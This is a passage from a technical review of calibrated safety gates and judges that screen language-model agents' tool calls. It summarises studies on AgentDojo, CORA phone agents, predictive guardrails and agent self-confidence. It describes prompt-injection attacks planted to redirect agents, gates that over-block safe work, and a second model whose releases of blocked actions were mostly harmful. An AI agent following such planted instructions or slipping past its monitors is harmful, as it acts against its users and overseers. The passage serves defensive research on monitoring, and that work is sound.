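A verifier that can check answers before release could replace the gate. On the medical exam questions, 31.5% of the model's answers were wrong. A verifier that withheld exactly those would have released the other 68.5% with no failures, whereas the gate released 39.4% with an 11.4% failure rate. The verifier in the experiments used an answer key, which a real hospital wouldn't have for new questions. But the hospital in the main example uses rules about doses and drug conflicts, which it could apply before release.

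The method is therefore useful mainly when the verifier is too slow or expensive to run before every decision. For the firm, the verifier could be a person who reviews a random sample of proposals each evening, including blocked ones. Khosravi and Huo allow for delayed checks and random samples. Reviewing a random tenth of proposals can make certification take up to ten times as long. The reviewer also has to judge whether an unsent email would have done harm from its text, so the guarantee covers the reviewer's judgement, not the actual harm.

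### Late outcomes

El Halabi and Brandt study adaptive conformal inference when every outcome arrives after a fixed delay. With a delay of five rounds, the outcome of round 1 sets the working target for round 6, which then affects round 11. The rule therefore runs as five separate sequences, each updated using only a fifth of the outcomes.

The bound grows in proportion to the delay. After 1,000 rounds with a delay of ten, the bound rises from 4.6 points to 46, and the upper bound for a gate rises from 0.6 points to 6. Both return to their original values after 10,000 rounds.

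A single sequence that uses each outcome as it arrives does much better. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to D rounds adds only D/T to their bound after T rounds. In the earlier example with a 2% target, a delay of ten rounds raises the limit after 1,000 rounds from 2.5% to 3.5%.

These are still long-run averages. If a regime usually lasts 50 rounds and outcomes arrive after 100, the gate is often adjusting to a regime that has already ended. El Halabi and Brandt measure the ratio of this delay to the time over which past errors remain informative. In simulations, the ratio largely explained performance when each error resembled the one before, but it was less predictive when regimes switched at random.

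### Missing outcomes

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents an update rule for robots that receive only occasional labels, in the form of corrections from a person. The rule adjusts a threshold directly, but only when a label arrives, and divides each adjustment by the probability of receiving that label. If labels arrive 10% of the time, each adjustment is ten times as large, so the average adjustment is the same as with complete labels.

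The paper states a bound for every run, but this can't be correct as written, because if no label arrives during a run, the threshold never moves and every decision could be wrong. Such runs are very unlikely when there are many rounds, so the method can still work well in practice. On Amazon stock prices with 10% of the labels, it kept coverage close to the 90% target with small or medium step sizes, but large steps produced very wide prediction intervals.

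Every case must have a known, nonzero probability of being labelled. A gate that never audits blocked actions violates this condition. Suppose the firm reviews all 700 permitted actions in its monthly log and a random 10% of the 300 blocked ones. It would find all 6 unsafe permitted actions and, on average, 3.4 of the 34 unsafe blocked ones. Multiplying 3.4 by ten gives 34 unsafe blocked actions, and so the correct miss rate of 6/40, or 15%. If the firm instead reviewed only the blocked actions that users complained about, it would mostly see safe ones and would overestimate the miss rate.

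Permitted actions can also have missing outcomes, because some harm goes unnoticed. If the firm counts every action without a complaint as safe and discovers only half of the harmful ones, an updating rule with a 2% target can allow a true rate of 4%. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the recorded losses matter less over time, provided they average zero, but unnoticed harm always makes the recorded losses too low. The firm can estimate the share of harm it discovers by auditing a random sample of permitted actions. If that share is half, it should set the target for discovered harm at 1% to keep the true rate near 2%.

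## How have calibrated gates performed on language-model agents?

A guarantee limits how often a gate permits unsafe actions. The amount of safe work the gate blocks depends on the judge, so an operator has to measure it. Few researchers have measured it with language-model agents, and most of their tests date from 2026. Several of the gates they tested reduced harm mainly by blocking a large share of all the agent's proposed actions.

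### Twenty-three judges on the same instructions

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo. The 97 ordinary user tasks counted as safe, and the 35 goals that an attacker might plant counted as unsafe. He split the instructions in half 500 different ways, each time setting each judge's threshold on one half and measuring its errors on the other.

With a 5% target for the miss rate, there were too few unsafe cases to set a useful threshold, so every threshold blocked all instructions. With a 10% target, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of unsafe instructions and blocked 78% of safe ones (95% interval 66% to 90%). With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of unsafe instructions, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so it may not have met the target.

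The 1.0% miss rate is far below the 10% target partly because the calibration sets were so small. With only 17 or 18 unsafe cases, a 10% target puts the threshold at the lowest unsafe score, which misses about 5% of unsafe cases on average if no scores are tied. Ties probably account for the rest of the difference, because the judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100. This threshold can also make the gate block most safe instructions if a single unsafe instruction in the calibration set is scored as harmless.

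The judges received only the text of each instruction, without the tool call or anything that happened before it. "Send the client list to this address" could be a routine request from the user or an attacker's instruction planted in an incoming email, and the text alone doesn't show which. A judge that also receives the source of the instruction might block fewer safe actions than these judges did.

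Ray repeated the calibration on three other datasets, one of which he put together himself. With a 10% target, three sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, blocked these shares of safe cases:

| Judge | Ray's own set (60 tool calls) | AgentHarm (352 tasks) | InjecAgent (79 instructions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | 58% | 61% | 37% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3% | 32% | 94% |
| 32 billion parameters | 4% | 44% | 46% |

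The average miss rate was below 10% in all nine combinations, but the false-block rate was much less predictable. The 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3% of safe cases in one dataset and 94% in InjecAgent, although the second figure is imprecise because InjecAgent has only 17 safe instructions. AgentHarm provides better evidence because it has 176 safe and 176 unsafe tasks. The false-block rate ranged from 32% to 84% across the eight judges tested on it. More calibration data would probably not have helped much there, because the judges gave similar scores to too many safe and unsafe tasks.

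A model sold as a guardrail isn't necessarily a better judge of agent actions. Llama Guard 3, which screens text for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in Ray's own set but only 54% of the unsafe instructions from AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of about 10% in both. Ray also found that altering the judges' input raised the miss rate significantly for 8 of 11 judges.

### Gates in front of a running agent

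In a second experiment, Ray ran a complete agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model in AgentDojo's simulated banking, messaging, travel and office systems. The tests included instructions planted to redirect the agent. A gate scored each tool call before execution and dropped the call if its score reached a fixed threshold. Ray did not calibrate any of the thresholds, so no conformal guarantee applies to the results. Each condition had 949 episodes.

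| | No gate | 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Episodes with a successful attack | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. The lighter gate reduced them to 30, but this change was not significant once the analysis allowed for differences between the four systems.

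The stricter gate used the weaker judge, which had done little better than chance at telling user instructions from untrusted ones. Much of the stricter gate's protection therefore seems to come from how often it blocked. If each attack needed one call and a gate blocked 78% of calls at random, about 10 of the 45 attacks would still succeed, compared with the 4 observed. (The comparison is rough, because some attacks need several calls and the agent can try again.)

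The office tasks give the clearest measure of over-blocking. No attack succeeded in any of those 560 episodes, with or without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the banking tasks it blocked 91% of calls, but completion fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of blocked calls is therefore a poor guide to how much work is lost, possibly because an agent may repeat a blocked call several times and each attempt is counted.

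All 45 successful attacks occurred in the other 389 episodes, where the stricter gate reduced the success rate from 11.6% to 1.0%. The overall figures of 4.7% and 0.4% therefore depend partly on how many office tasks the benchmark contains.

Ray then reran these 389 episodes and compared each one with and without a gate. For the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. He attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocked calls changing what the agent did next. Some may be due to chance, since 45 attacks succeeded against the ungated agent in the first run and 38 in the second.

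A judge that does well on fixed instructions may still add little protection in a running agent. Ray tried Gemma-2-9B, his reference judge in the first experiment, at three thresholds between 0.90 and 0.98. None reduced successful attacks significantly. In the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

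### A calibrated gate for phone agents

*CORA* adds a calibrated gate to agents that operate a phone by tapping, swiping and typing. Its judge is a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 1,588 labelled steps. The judge takes the screen, the user's goal and the proposed action as input, and treats text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. Conformal risk control sets the threshold for blocking an action. A second model reviews blocked actions and decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop the task.

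The paper states that a 1% target keeps selective risk, the harmful share of autonomous actions, at or below 1% on average. But its formula bounds only the joint harm rate, because it averages over all proposals, including blocked ones. If the gate executes half of all proposals, a joint harm rate of 1% means that 2% of executed actions are harmful.

The main test used Phone-Harm, a new benchmark with 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. One set of baselines consisted of AutoGLM, an existing phone agent, alone and with three simpler safeguards. On the harmful tasks, the paper reports these results:

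| Method | Harmful executed actions, as a share of all steps | Steps executed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGLM without a gate | 3.6% | 44.4% |
| With a safety prompt | 4.3% | 45.5% |
| With keyword rules | 24.4% | 47.5% |
| With a second model as critic | 4.3% | 46.5% |
| With the calibrated gate | 4.4% | 79.8% |

The calibrated gate did not reduce harm compared with the ungated agent. The paper defends the gate on the grounds that the gated agent executed far more steps at a similar rate of harm. That comparison is hard to interpret, because under the paper's definition an ungated agent should execute all of its steps, not the reported 44.4%. The paper also reports harm as a share of executed steps. This can never be lower than harm as a share of all steps, yet it is lower for three of the eight methods tested, so at least some of the figures don't follow the stated definitions.

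For the calibrated gate, harmful actions made up 4.4% of all steps and 5.3% of executed ones. In this test, the gate would meet a 5% limit on joint harm but not on selective risk. The guarantee doesn't cover these results, because the calibration cases came from a different source than the Phone-Harm tasks. The harm labels are also uncertain. An automated judge assigned them, and for some types of task it was instructed to answer "not harmful" when the evidence was insufficient, which may have hidden some harm.

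Another experiment with a 5% target used 1,075 steps closer to the calibration data. The gate executed 90.0% of them, and harmful executed actions made up 2.4% of all steps. The paper describes these steps both as a calibration pool and as held-out data, so the 2.4% may not be an independent check.

The same experiment suggests that the second model weakens the gate. With that model's decisions included and the threshold unchanged, execution rises to 93.3% and harm to 5.7%, which is above the target. That is 36 more executed actions and 35 more harmful ones. If both sets of figures describe the same steps, nearly every blocked action that the second model released was harmful. A guarantee for the threshold doesn't cover a component that can overrule the gate, so an operator should calibrate on the whole system's final decision.

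The rate of over-blocking again depended on the benchmark. On the harmless Phone-Harm tasks, *CORA* sent only 0.42% of steps to the second model. On MobileRisk, an existing benchmark, it detected 76.5% of risky cases but flagged 53.9% of safe ones. On 20 ordinary phone tasks, the agent completed 8 with the gate and 6 without it, which is too small a difference to show that the gate helped. The average time per step rose from 20.5 to 21.4 seconds with the gate.

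### Gates that predict consequences

Some gates use a model to predict an action's consequences, to try to catch harm that appears only several steps later. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach with four agent models. They did not calibrate the gates statistically, but their results are relevant to any gate that blocks an action and prompts the agent for another.

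In one condition, the agent could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In another, the gate obtained a prediction for every eligible action and returned the action for revision if the prediction showed too much risk. By default, the same model served as agent and predictor. The tests used HarnessAudit, which covers digital office work, and IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks. The table compares agents without predictions to agents with mandatory checks:

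| Agent model | HarnessAudit safety score (0–100) | HarnessAudit completion score (0–100) | IS-Bench tasks confirmed completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

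Mandatory checks raised the safety score of all four models in office work, though two completed noticeably less. In household tasks, only Gemini improved. The checks also multiplied token use by 6.3 in office work and by 3.2 in household tasks. Optional predictions changed safety scores in office work only slightly, by between −3.4 and +2.6 points.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In the optional condition, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction during the household tasks, yet it safely completed 22.0% of them, compared with 27.5% in the condition without predictions. If offering the tool had no effect, two runs of the same agent can differ by more than 5 percentage points.

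Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the content of the predictions mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B in office work, they replaced the explanations in the feedback with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while the completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score dropped to 13.7.

An uninformative gate can therefore score higher on safety than an informative one if it disrupts enough of the agent's work. To measure a judge's contribution, an experimenter should compare it with an uninformative gate that blocks just as often. Neither Ray's reruns nor the tests of *CORA* included this comparison.

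Better predictions didn't solve the problem either. In one condition, a sandbox executed each proposed action and reported the actual result, but the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the model's own predictions, because the agent still broke rules at later steps. A separate test on recorded runs showed that several models detected fewer risky actions when they had to predict further ahead. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly stable because most actions were safe, and a model could be right about those while missing the risky ones.

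### Can the agent's own confidence serve as a score?

The agent could also act as its own judge by reporting its confidence at each step, which would take fewer resources than a separate judge. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested how informative such reports are. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents. It could search for up to six steps, and at every step it estimated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The agent made 954 estimates in total and answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

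Lin and colleagues fitted a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone. The average gap between predicted and actual success was 12.5 percentage points for the agent's estimates and 4.6 for the baseline, though the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The agent's estimates also ranked runs poorly. An estimate from a successful run was higher than one from a failed run about 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the baseline, and this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

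The error also changed direction during a run. The agent's average estimate was 16.6 points too low at the first step and 32.0 points too high at the sixth. A gate that applied one threshold to these estimates would be too strict early in a run and too loose later, when the agent may be about to commit to a result. Adjusting the estimates using pooled data from all steps reduced the average gap to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

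The step number is always available to the gate, so an operator could set separate thresholds for early and late steps. That requires enough late cases. In this test, most runs ended after three steps, so the fifth and sixth steps each supplied fewer than 30 estimates.

The problem remained when Lin and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent's estimates had a significantly higher average squared error than the step-number baseline. These experiments also measured whether answers were correct, not whether actions were harmful. An agent can be rightly confident that it will complete a task the user never authorised, so even perfect confidence estimates might be a poor measure of safety.

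### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all of these results come from recent preprints by the people who developed the methods, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiments. Ray's code and stored scores are public, so his calculations are easier to check, but rerunning them on the same scores wouldn't show whether the results hold for other agents.

The tests also cover different parts of the problem. Ray calibrated thresholds on fixed instructions but used uncalibrated ones in his running agent. *CORA* applied a calibrated threshold to phone agents, but its guarantee doesn't cover its main test. Rahman and colleagues calibrated separate thresholds for argument roles and replayed recorded runs. Khosravi and Huo tested Conformal Selective Acting on question answering, and the simulator for *SafeCommit* contained no language model. These experiments can't show how well a conformal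 threshold set on ungated logs meets its target when a live agent reacts to being blocked.

Small calibration sets limit what even a well-designed test could establish. Showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 5% requires at least 59 unsafe cases, but there are only 35 unsafe AgentDojo instructions. Repeatedly splitting those 35 makes the average more stable but adds no new unsafe cases. Many episodes in the reruns also share tasks and planted goals, so the 949 episodes contain less information than 949 independent ones would.

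Newer models may perform better or worse than these figures. The agent in the reruns completed only a quarter of its tasks and was hard to redirect partly because it was not very capable. Ray notes that a stronger agent would solve more tasks but also be easier to attack successfully. Newer judges may also separate safe and unsafe actions more reliably, although model size alone did not predict performance among the 23 judges he compared.

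Benchmarks also contain a much larger share of unsafe cases than ordinary work does. In the AgentDojo test, 27% of the instructions were unsafe, compared with 4% of proposals in the building firm's log, so a benchmark's joint harm rate and selective risk don't apply to the firm. The false-block rate applies more readily if the firm's safe cases are similar to the benchmark's. At the 78% false-block rate measured for Gemma-2-9B, a gate would stop about 749 of the firm's 960 safe proposals each month. At 32%, the lowest rate on AgentHarm with a 10% target, it would stop about 307, or roughly ten a day for someone to review.
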